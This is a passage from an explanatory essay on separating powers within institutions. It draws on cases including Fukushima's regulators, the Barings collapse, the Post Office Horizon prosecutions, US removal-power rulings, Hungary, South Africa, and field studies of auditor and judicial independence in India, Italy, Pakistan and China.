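Japan kept promotion and safety together much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, founded in 2001, sat inside the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between promotion and safety work. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric reported that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had concealed damage. Officials took two years to make the matter public, and meanwhile gave his name to TEPCO. In 2007 the safety agency asked another power company to recruit people to ask friendly questions at a public meeting about nuclear fuel.

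On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off the power that cooled its reactors, and three melted down. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the power companies had captured their regulators. Both the safety agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power at the site. Years earlier, regulators had decided that power companies need not prepare for a long blackout, then asked the companies to write the justification.

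That request also suggests that the regulators lacked expertise. Officials in the safety agency changed posts every few years, so they depended on the companies' engineers to explain the risks. TEPCO also withheld information. In 2008 it calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, higher than the wave that later struck, but it did not give the agency this figure until four days before the disaster. A fully separate agency might have been no better informed, but it would have had less reason to accept the company's assurances.

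In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The law said that the Authority's staff should not return to ministries that promote nuclear power, so that concern for their future careers would not influence their decisions. The Authority has been much stricter than the agency. It required every reactor to meet new standards before restarting, and in 2024 it refused to let one restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. The disaster would have led to some of this strictness under any arrangement, because the public had lost trust in the industry.

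The separation has already weakened a little. A 2023 law moved the limit on reactors' working lives out of the statute that the Authority enforces and gave the power to approve extensions to the economy ministry, which wants the electricity. The Authority still inspects old reactors and can stop an unsafe one. One of its five commissioners voted against the 2023 change because he saw no safety reason for it.

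### Barings and the segregation of duties

A company can separate functions within a single office, which accountants call the segregation of duties. The collapse of Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks, is the usual example of what can happen without it. Nick Leeson ran the bank's futures business in Singapore. He made large bets on the Japanese stock market and hid the losses in an account numbered 88888, while his managers believed he was making safe profits from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. The losses grew from £2 million at the end of 1992 to £23 million a year later, £208 million by the end of 1994 and £827 million by the time the bank failed in February 1995.

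Leeson could hide these losses because he also supervised the settlement office, which processed his trades and kept the records. A well-run firm would have given the four main duties to different people:

| Duty | Who usually does it | Who did it at Barings in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising, or approving a transaction | A trader, within limits set by a manager | Leeson |
| Holding, or controlling money and other assets | A treasury department | Leeson, who could sign cheques and request money from London |
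| Recording, or entering the transaction in the books | Settlement staff who do not report to the trader | Settlement staff who reported to Leeson |
| Reconciling, or comparing the books with outside records | Somebody with none of the other duties | Leeson, who signed off the comparisons |

Suppose a trader loses £10 million on an unauthorised bet. The exchange demands a cash deposit to cover the loss. The treasury department will not pay until it knows which trade the money is for. If the trader says it is for a customer, the settlement staff will find no such customer in their books. If one of them invents an entry, the person who reconciles the accounts will notice that it does not match the exchange's statement. The trader therefore needs several people to help or be careless, while Leeson needed only to give instructions to his own staff.

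Barings had several chances to catch Leeson. Early on, he had a consultant change the software to leave account 88888 out of most of the reports sent to London. One daily file still included it, but London's computer didn't recognise the number and set the entries aside. By the end, London had sent Singapore more than £700 million without matching the payments to actual customers. In the summer of 1994 the bank's internal auditors warned that Leeson could start transactions and then have them recorded however he wanted. They recommended that he stop supervising the settlement staff, signing cheques and approving reconciliations. His managers did not make sure he stopped.

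The official inquiry, by the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision, put much of the blame on those managers. They disagreed about which of them was responsible for Leeson, and few understood how he could make such large profits at so little risk. His false profits also increased the bonus pool, so people who might have questioned the profits stood to gain from them. Leeson's two jobs explain how he hid the losses, but not why Barings kept sending him money for two and a half years.

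After Barings, regulators put more pressure on banks to separate trading from settlement. This made such fraud harder but did not end it. At the French bank Société Générale, where other people checked the trades, Jérôme Kerviel still built hidden positions that cost the bank €4.9 billion in January 2008. He had once worked in a department that processed trades, so he knew what the checkers looked for. The bank's own investigation found that his trading had set off more than 70 alerts. Staff had often asked him to explain and accepted his answers.

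### The Post Office as victim, investigator and prosecutor

Self-employed sub-postmasters run most branches of the government-owned British Post Office. From 1999 the Post Office made them use Horizon, an accounting system from the computer company Fujitsu. If Horizon recorded more cash than was in the till, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster. It also suspected many sub-postmasters of theft. Although the Post Office was the alleged victim, it sent its own investigators, and its own lawyers decided whether to prosecute.

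Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them, and public prosecutors, including those in Scotland and Northern Ireland, prosecuted the rest. The Post Office needed no special power to do this, because almost anyone can bring a private prosecution in England and Wales.

The Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters over some shortfalls that were created by errors in Horizon, its accounting system, when no money was missing. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. An independent prosecutor might have asked whether the money was actually gone. The Post Office had strong reasons not to ask, because it was recovering the alleged losses and its whole business depended on Horizon. If one sub-postmaster proved that the system was unreliable, hundreds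 of other cases would be in doubt.

Unlike the College of Physicians, which had also judged Dr Bonham, the Post Office brought its cases before independent judges and juries. They still convicted innocent people, partly because of the law on computer evidence. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England had to show that a computer had been working properly before relying on its records. Parliament repealed this rule because it was awkward to apply, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster could hardly find such evidence, since the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults.

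The Post Office had a legal duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence, but often failed to do so. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked before her trial for more information about Horizon's errors and did not get most of it. In 2010 a jury convicted her of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, who had given evidence at her trial and others, had failed to mention faults he knew about. The Post Office did not pass this advice on to the people convicted, and their lawyers first saw it in 2020.

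In many cases no court tested the evidence. The Post Office would charge someone with theft and then offer to drop the charge in return for a guilty plea to false accounting and repayment of the money. People who feared prison accepted. Investigators also told some sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, so each seemed to be an isolated case.

The Post Office's stake was only one cause of the wrongful convictions. In Scotland, the Post Office could investigate, but an independent prosecutor decided whether to bring charges. Innocent people were still convicted there, because prosecutors relied on the Post Office for evidence and trusted its computer system, Horizon. Taking the decision to prosecute away from the Post Office in England would probably have stopped some of the cases there. It would have stopped more if the new prosecutor could have examined Horizon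 without the Post Office's permission.

The error came to light through a civil case. More than 500 sub-postmasters sued together, which gave them enough money and evidence to challenge the system. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained errors capable of causing shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and held that prosecuting these people had been an affront to justice. But appeals were slow, and many of the victims were old or had died by the time Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. Legislatures very rarely overturn verdicts like this, and some lawyers worried about the precedent.

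A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that about 1,000 people had been convicted, about 10,000 were eligible for compensation, and at least 13 may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Williams concluded that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce false data. The Post Office had still maintained that its data was always accurate.

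The Post Office has brought no prosecutions of this kind since 2015, so people are no longer at risk of being convicted in its prosecutions on its own faulty evidence, but ending the prosecutions did not make the accounts correct. In a 2024 survey for the inquiry, more than half of the sub-postmasters who replied said they had recently had unexplained discrepancies in a later version of Horizon. Many had settled them with their own money.

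## Why do formally separate bodies sometimes act as one?

Splitting a regulator in two achieves little if the same person can dismiss the heads of both parts. The same is true of a whole government if one party controls its legislature, courts, prosecutors and auditors, even when they are separate in law.

Madison expected ambition to keep the branches of government from acting as one. In *Federalist 51* (1788), he argued that each office-holder needed both the legal means and a personal motive to resist encroachment by the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." By this reasoning, a senator who enjoys power will defend the Senate's powers, even against a president whose policies the senator likes. Officials don't have to be virtuous for this to work, but they do have to care more about the strength of their own office than about anything they share with officials in other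 branches.

### Loyalty to the office or to the party

Two American law professors, Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that officials mostly put their party before their branch. Madison did not foresee the national parties that formed within a few years of the Constitution's adoption. A member of Congress who makes Congress stronger shares the benefit with 534 colleagues, but one who embarrasses a president of the same party may lose the party's money or nomination. So Congress checks a president much less when the president's own party controls it. According to *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* in the Law School Magazine, Pildes sees the central competition in government as between parties, not branches. In the formula for two corrupt bodies, a shared party raises the correlation between them.

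Trump's second impeachment trial, in 2021, was a hard test for Madison's theory, because he was charged with inciting an attack on the building where the senators worked. All 50 senators on the Democratic side voted to convict, but only 7 of the 50 Republicans did, so the vote fell ten short of the 67 needed.

Party loyalty has limits. In 2019, 12 Republican senators voted for a resolution to end the national emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Some of them said Congress should decide how to spend public money. Trump vetoed the resolution, and too few Republicans in Congress were willing to override the veto.

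The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) replies that Madison's system has broken down when members of Congress resist only presidents of the other party, and that they can and should protect their institution whoever is president. The disagreement matters for reform. Congress might repair a broken system by giving its members more reason to care about Congress, but if the system never worked well, it may be better to give the opposition party powers of its own. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force a parliamentary inquiry.

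Levinson and Pildes's argument fits judges less well than legislators. Trump appointed Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court, but both voted against his emergency tariffs in February 2026. They hold office for life, so they don't need his support to keep their seats.

### Appointment and removal

Madison thought the members of each branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. He made an exception for judges, partly because he expected permanent tenure to end any sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them. The power to dismiss someone creates a more lasting dependence than the single favour of appointing them, because the threat remains for as long as they hold the job.

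The Federal Reserve's board shows how much a president's control over a formally separate body depends on the power to dismiss its members. It has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. If nobody leaves early, a president fills two seats in a four-year term and needs most of a second term to choose a majority. A president who could dismiss governors at will could choose a majority as soon as the Senate confirmed the replacements. Dismissing one governor might be enough to make the others comply for fear of losing their own seats.

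The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and protects consumers, had similar safeguards. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By law, a president could remove them only on the grounds that applied to nuclear regulators, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

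The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's protections in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work was mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". It overruled that decision by 6 votes to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who must be able to remove them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and Roberts counted all of this as executive power. He quoted Hamilton's warning that having several executives "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". With one president in charge, voters know whom to blame and dismiss. Roberts also argued that protecting agencies from the president doesn't free them from politics, because it tends to increase Congress's influence over them.

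The argument from accountability to voters is strongest for large policy choices that voters notice. But voters elect a president every four years on every issue at once, and they can't vote out a second-term president, who is barred from standing again. Accountability to voters also doesn't explain why a president should influence who wins a particular case. The Court left open whether judges of specialised courts within the government, such as the Tax Court, can keep their protection from dismissal. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026) reported in August that an appeals court would consider in the autumn the dismissal of two immigration judges.

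Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, wrote that the ruling gave the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown". She feared that decisions about workplace safety, energy or dangerous products would depend on who was in favour with the White House. Her list of affected agencies included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where Trump had already dismissed Christopher Hanson. She admitted that nobody could be sure whether the change would bring accountability or oppression, and thought that uncertainty was a reason to leave the choice to Congress and the president.

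Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of this worry. Congress had given independent agencies powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed that presidents would not control them. He wrote that in the agencies' in-house tribunals "the house is white" now, meaning that the president controls them. A company that the president disliked might survive one agency's investigation, then face a new rule from a second agency and prosecution by a third.

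The FTC combined rule-setting, enforcement and dispute resolution even before the ruling, but now one person can direct many such agencies together. Gorsuch would return rule-setting to Congress and judging to the courts. That would address the combination of powers within each agency, but Congress would have to write far more detailed laws.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could also break agencies up, or require more than a bare majority of commissioners to approve a decision. Either change would need a law, which the president might veto. Gorsuch points out that Congress gave these powers away by simple majorities and may need two-thirds of both houses to take them back. A bipartisan voting rule would also be useless if all the commissioners came from one party. NPR's *Supreme Court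 cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that only Republicans remained at the FTC, and that nothing stops a president from leaving the other seats empty.

Legal protection is only one source of independence. Gorsuch notes that the law never expressly protected members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, from dismissal. But presidents and courts had generally acted as if it did. An agency like this can lose its actual independence even if its statute still reads the same.

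### The Federal Reserve exception

In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations of mortgage fraud. No president had done this in the central bank's 111-year history. The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026) on the same day as Slaughter's case. Five of the nine justices let Cook stay in office while she fights the dismissal, because Trump had not given her proper notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it. The Court has not decided whether the allegations are true or would justify removing her.

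The law allows a president to remove Federal Reserve governors only "for cause". Roberts wrote that this phrase must mean something substantial, because otherwise a president could use any past misstep as a pretext for removal, and every governor would have that in mind when voting. He held that the protection was constitutional because the Federal Reserve follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816 and kept out of the president's control.

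Roberts's historical argument fits poorly with his ruling on the FTC. The Federal Reserve also regulates banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks like executive power. Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Sotomayor agreed that politicians should not control monetary policy, but asked why the principle should stop there. Nuclear regulators have no eighteenth-century precedent, but a government that wants cheap electricity before an election may be as tempted to relax nuclear safety as to create inflation.

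### Hungary after 2010

In Hungary the governing party used appointments to take over one institution after another. In April 2010 Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, and its small ally won 53% of the party-list vote but 68% of the seats in parliament (263 of 386). Two-thirds of parliament's single chamber could amend the constitution, so Fidesz needed nobody else's consent. In an abstract reproduced by Election Law Blog, the legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum extends Levinson and Pildes's argument to all forms of government, including parliamentary ones that combine legislature and executive by design. He adds that the voting system shapes the parties and the results. A more proportional system would have left Fidesz well short of two-thirds.

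Fidesz first changed how parliament chose constitutional judges. Each party used to have one seat on the nominating committee, so the government needed support from other parties. From July 2010 the seats matched the parties' strength in parliament, which let Fidesz nominate judges alone. When the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax that autumn, parliament barred it from reviewing most tax and budget laws. In 2011 parliament enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and lengthened their terms from 9 years to 12. By 2013 Fidesz had chosen most of the judges.

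Parliament next cut the retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them, many in senior posts. The European Union's highest court ruled against this in November 2012, but by then other people held many of the jobs. A new office took charge of appointing judges, and parliament gave the wife of a senior Fidesz politician a nine-year term as head of the office. Péter Polt, a former member of Fidesz, became chief prosecutor for nine years and later won a second term.

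Fidesz also chose all five members of a new Media Council, which awarded broadcasting licences, and gave them nine-year terms. In 2018 owners friendly to the party gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition review.

A budget council and a president chosen under Orbán could together have brought down a later Hungarian government, although the two were formally separate. Parliament took away the staff of the old Fiscal Council, which had criticised the government's figures, and then gave a new three-member council the power to veto budgets that broke a limit on public debt. If parliament had no budget by 31 March, the president could dissolve it.

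Long terms helped Fidesz here for the same reason they help the Federal Reserve resist a new president. They protect whoever holds the office, including people a party has appointed to obstruct its successors. The two-thirds rule forced parties to agree while none of them held two-thirds of the seats, but once Fidesz did, it could fill the posts alone, and a later government with an ordinary majority could not undo its choices.

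Fidesz did all this through votes in parliament. Unlike the Nazis before the Enabling Act, it did not lock up opposition deputies, and it kept holding elections it could lose.

### What the 2026 election changed

Fidesz lost the election on 12 April 2026 to Tisza, a party led by Péter Magyar. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats (n-tv, *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental*, 2026), eight more than it needed for a two-thirds majority.

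Magyar regarded President Tamás Sulyok as a "puppet" of Orbán (Stan, *Cutremur pe scena politică din Ungaria*, 2026). On 13 July parliament amended the constitution to remove him (ABC News, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026). The amendment also introduced age limits for constitutional judges and term limits for members of parliament. Sulyok signed it and stepped down, saying he had no choice (The Irish Times, *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026).

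The election showed that voters could still remove a government that had controlled the courts, the prosecutors and much of the press for over a decade. But Hungary's recovery also depended on a landslide. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have needed opposition votes, and many of Orbán's appointees could have stayed for years.

Tisza also had to use Fidesz's methods. It rewrote the constitution to remove one office-holder, and its age limits for judges resemble Fidesz's lower retirement age of 2012. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the dismissal of Sulyok and of Polt, who had moved from chief prosecutor to president of the Constitutional Court, "a perilous but necessary adventure". Leaving them in place would have let the losing party keep some control of the state, but each removal makes the next one easier to justify.

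Magyar now wants a new constitution. A good test of it will be whether Tisza gives up the power to fill these posts alone, for example by requiring some opposition support for each judge, however large the government's majority.

### South Africa, where some institutions held

South Africa also had a dominant party, but Jacob Zuma, president from 2009 to 2018, never controlled every institution. A judicial inquiry led by Raymond Zondo found in 2022 that Zuma had helped the Gupta family, friends and business partners of his son, to profit from the state. It linked contracts worth about 57 billion rand to what South Africans call "state capture".

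The institutions that gave way and those that resisted had different rules for choosing and removing their leaders:

| Institution | Who chose its leaders | Who could remove them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| State companies | Ministers | Ministers | Boards approved inflated contracts |
| Tax service | The president | The president | Its new head broke up important investigative units |
| National prosecutors | The president | The president, after an inquiry and subject to parliament | Zuma paid one chief to leave |
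| Public Protector, an official watchdog | The president, after a 60% vote in parliament | Two-thirds of parliament, on limited grounds | Investigated Zuma |
| Constitutional Court | The president, mostly from a judicial commission's list | Two-thirds of parliament, after the commission found fault | Ruled against Zuma |

Transnet, South Africa's state freight company, shows how much money could be at stake in controlling a board. The estimated cost of its order for 1,064 locomotives rose from 38.6 billion rand to 54.5 billion. The prosecutors had stronger formal protection because their chief had a ten-year term, but in 2015 President Jacob Zuma agreed to pay the chief, Mxolisi Nxasana, 17.3 million rand to resign. The Constitutional Court later held the deal unlawful.

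Thuli Madonsela, the Public Protector, found in 2014 that Zuma should repay part of the public money spent on his private home. He refused, and parliament, where his African National Congress (ANC) had a majority, backed him. In 2016 the Constitutional Court unanimously ruled that he and parliament had both broken the constitution. Mogoeng Mogoeng, whom Zuma had made chief justice, wrote the judgment. Later that year Madonsela called for an inquiry into the Guptas, and said the chief justice should choose the judge to lead it, because Zuma had a conflict of interest.

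The ruling party's share of seats in parliament mattered here, as in Hungary. The ANC won 264 of 400 seats in 2009, three short of the two-thirds it would have needed to remove Madonsela or rewrite most of the constitution without other parties' votes. But an ordinary majority was enough to protect Zuma, who survived a vote of no confidence in 2017 by 198 to 177, even though the ballot was secret. Zondo's inquiry criticised parliament for failing to hold his government to account.

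The rules explain only part of this. Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, had the same legal protection, but courts set aside several of her reports, and parliament removed her in 2023. In December 2017 Cyril Ramaphosa defeated Zuma's preferred candidate for the ANC leadership by 179 votes out of about 4,700, and two months later the party, not the courts, forced Zuma out. The courts and the Public Protector had kept the evidence in public view until the ANC had a reason to act on it.

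### Why voters remove checks

Orbán won three more elections after weakening the checks on his government. Friendly media helped him, and some of his voters may not have known or cared about the courts. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) shows that voters may want fewer checks even when they fully understand what they are doing.

In one model, a poor majority elects a president who wants money but also cares about the poor, and a rich elite can bribe him. Checks stop the president from taking public funds for himself, which leaves him short of money, so the elite can bribe him cheaply. A president who can already take public funds values a bribe less.

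A numerical example makes this clearer. Suppose that only the rich pay taxes, which can raise at most 100. Let T be what the poor receive and m be what the president pockets, whether from rents or bribes. His satisfaction is

10√m + T.

The square root means that each extra unit of money matters less to him than the one before. With checks and no bribery, he pockets nothing and the poor receive all 100, so his satisfaction is 100. The rich can do better by offering him 25 to halve the taxes. His satisfaction is then still 10 × 5 + 50 = 100, so slightly more than 25 will persuade him.

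Without checks, the president takes 25 for himself and gives 75 to the poor, which brings his satisfaction to 125. The rich would have to pay at least 100 in taxes and bribes combined to keep him equally satisfied, so they gain nothing from bribing him.

| Arrangement | The poor receive | The president pockets | The rich pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, no bribery | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Checks, with bribery | 50 | 25 | 75 |
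| No checks | 75 | 25 | 100 |

If the rich can arrange a bribe with probability q, the poor expect 100 − 50q with checks and 75 without them, so they should vote to remove the checks if q is more than one-half. In the full model, removal is more likely where the elite is well organised, incomes are very unequal, and the state can tax heavily, since the poor then have more to lose from a president who changes sides.

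Acemoglu and colleagues apply this to three Latin American countries:

- In Venezuela, 72% of voters approved Hugo Chávez's constitution in 1999. It replaced two legislative chambers with one and moved powers to the president, and the legislature later let him rule by decree for long periods.
- In Ecuador, 64% approved a constitution in 2008 that let Rafael Correa suspend the legislature and take monetary policy back from the central bank.
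- In Bolivia, 61% approved greater powers for Evo Morales in 2009. His party lacked two-thirds of the constitutional assembly, so he did not get the single chamber or the unlimited re-election that he wanted.

Supporters of all three presidents said that a wealthy oligarchy controlled the existing institutions. This fits the model's general idea, but as Acemoglu and colleagues admit, the presidents did not argue in their speeches that checks make a president cheaper to bribe. Voters may have trusted a popular leader, or wanted to weaken a legislature they thought the rich already controlled.

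The model also treats the choice as a single vote, so it leaves out how hard it can be for voters to reverse their choice. In 2016 Bolivians narrowly refused to let Morales stand for another term, but the constitutional court let him stand anyway. Venezuela's opposition won two-thirds of the legislature in December 2015, much as Tisza later did in Hungary. Before the new members took their seats, the old legislature put 13 new judges on the supreme court. The court suspended enough of the winners to break the two-thirds majority, and then declared the new legislature's acts void.

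## How strong is the measured evidence that separation works?

Most of the reforms described so far, including Britain's offshore safety regime and the Cornwallis Code, changed several things at once. To measure the effect of separation itself, researchers need to compare two similar groups of institutions and separate powers in only one, ideally chosen by lottery. Economists ran a trial of this kind in India. Reforms in Italy and Pakistan came close, because the end of an auditor's term or a judge's birthday determined which places changed first.

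### A lottery for auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires its most polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

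Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this system for two years, working with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was the 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit such audits. A lottery placed 233 of them in a treatment group, where four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
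- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the repeated ones.

Auditing under the old system was very dishonest. Auditors chosen by the plants they inspected reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 59% were over. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

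Across all pollutants, auditors chosen by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. In the treatment group this fell to about 5%, a reduction of 80%. Some audit firms worked for both groups at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the new scheme.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the treatment group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with reductions from almost zero to about 0.4 standard deviations. Part of the estimated effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the control group, but a smaller effect remains when the researchers limit those plants' influence.

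The plants that became cleaner were mostly the ones that had been furthest over the limit, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. An honest report gave a plant reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it.

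Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from independence. Some of it probably came from the accuracy bonus, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The repeat visits seem to have mattered too. Audit firms whose work had recently been checked became more accurate even at plants outside the scheme.

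Duflo and colleagues expect random assignment, higher fees and checks on readings to work poorly on their own. An auditor assigned by lot still can't do the job properly if the fee doesn't cover laboratory costs. If the fee rises but nobody checks the readings, the auditor can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. And if plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win work. The trial is therefore strong evidence for independence combined with proper funding and inspection, but it provides little evidence about independence alone. The two-year trial may also have been too short for auditors and the people checking them to start colluding.

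According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the regulator approved similar rules in 2012, citing the study, and put them into effect in January 2015.

### Mayors who lost their choice of auditor

An Italian reform comes closer to changing independence alone. Mayors used to have the decisive say in who audited their municipality's budget. From December 2012, local offices of the interior ministry drew auditors by lot from a list of accountants. The auditors' duties and the rules on their pay stayed the same. Each municipality switched when its auditor's three-year term ran out, at different times up to 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could therefore compare municipalities that had switched with those still waiting, in a sample of 5,603.

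The lottery left far fewer auditors with local ties. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, fewer than 1% lived there and about 1% shared a surname. Municipalities with a randomly chosen auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9% without cutting spending. Their property tax revenue rose by more than 20%, mainly because they taxed more property rather than raising rates. The gains were larger where more buildings had gone undeclared, which suggests that mayors had been tolerating tax evasion by people whose votes they wanted.

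Besides changing who chose the auditor, the reform brought almost 14,000 new people into the pool, and they might have been keener than the old auditors. But finances also improved in municipalities with 5,000 or more inhabitants, which could receive only auditors who had done the job before. The reform also stopped auditors from being reappointed for a second term. Finances improved more where the last auditor had still been eligible for one, as we would expect if auditors had been trying to please the mayor who could renew their contract.

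The national government wanted larger surpluses because it was trying to reduce Italy's debt, but residents who were paying more tax may not have wanted them. Choosing auditors by lot also has a drawback, because a mayor may know which accountant is best suited to the town. In a newer summary of the study, Vannutelli finds that the gains were larger where the auditor had more expertise, so a randomly chosen auditor with little expertise may be independent but not very useful. In December 2019 the large municipalities persuaded the national government to let them choose the heads of their audit committees again.

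### Who chooses the judges?

Unlike auditors, who only report what they find, judges make binding decisions. Until April 2010, Pakistan's president chose the judges of its High Courts, which hear complaints against the government. A constitutional amendment then gave the choice to a commission made up mostly of judges.

Mehmood (2021), in *The impact of Presidential appointment of judges*, studied 8,446 Pakistani cases decided between 1986 and 2019. The state won about 50% of its cases before the reform and 40% afterwards. This drop proves little about the reform, because judges might have become more willing to rule against the state anyway. A lawyers' movement had demanded the president's resignation in 2007, and Pakistan had returned from military to civilian rule in 2008.

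Mehmood used judges' ages to separate the reform from these other changes. High Court judges must retire at 62. When a judge reached that age after the 2010 reform, the commission chose the replacement, while benches with no retirements kept all of the president's appointees for the time being. The courts have 64 specialised benches, four in each of 16 districts. Mehmood compared benches in the same district and year, so national events such as the end of military rule should have affected both sides of the comparison.

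For every 10% of a bench's judges who retired in 2010, the state's share of victories fell by about 2 percentage points. A typical bench has seven judges, so one retirement meant a fall of about 3 points. Several further checks support the result:

- Retirements in 2007, 2008 and 2009, when the president still chose the replacements, had no such effect. The arrival of new judges therefore can't explain it.
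- Before the reform, benches with many retirements in 2010 were following the same trend as the others.
- Conviction rates did not change in criminal cases, most of which were minor and of little interest to politicians. The fall was largest, at 3 points for every 10% of judges, where people accused the government of taking their land.

The government is sometimes right, so fewer government victories do not necessarily mean better justice. Mehmood had a law firm rate the judgments. After the reform, judges more often decided cases on the evidence instead of a technicality, and the firm considered more of the decisions correct. Cases also took slightly less time. The ratings are lawyers' opinions, but they make it less likely that the new judges were merely hostile to the government.

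Who chose Pakistan's judges mattered, even though the judges had formal protection from dismissal both before and after the 2010 reform. Madison had hoped that permanent tenure would end judges' dependence on whoever appointed them. The president's appointees did not change their behaviour when the commission's appointees joined them. The two groups were alike in age, religion and experience, but the commission's judges were about 35% less likely to have run for political office. The reform seems to have worked mainly by changing who became a judge.

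The comparison became less clear-cut as the commission filled later vacancies on the other benches too, which probably makes the estimated effect too small. Hashimoto, Park and Wu (2024), in *Computational Reproducibility of "The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges"*, reran the calculations for the version that Mehmood published in 2022 and found only minor errors. They used the same court records, so the result still needs testing in another country. In October 2024, another amendment moved Pakistan back towards political control by adding members of parliament to the commission and leaving judges in a minority.

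Since 2014, China has been taking control of local courts' money and staff away from local governments to make the courts more independent. The reform reached different places at different times, and Liu, Lu and colleagues (2022) used this to estimate its effect in *Judicial Independence, Local Protectionism, and Economic Integration in China*. They found that local defendants' rate of winning against plaintiffs from elsewhere fell by 7.0%. The government decided where to begin, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a study based on a lottery or a retirement age would provide.

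People who work in the courts describe a much smaller change. Yueduan Wang, who interviewed Chinese judges, found that local officials kept considerable influence over budgets and appointments even where the province had formally taken over both. The province often lacked the staff and local knowledge to manage them itself. *Limits of Judicial Reforms*, which draws on interviews in four localities, concludes that most courts still depended on the local party and government, in some circumstances more than before.

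These findings are compatible. A local government may have stopped interfering in ordinary disputes between companies while keeping the means to interfere in cases it cares about. A court that answers to the province has become more independent of the town, but not of the Communist Party, which runs both governments.

### Comparing whole countries

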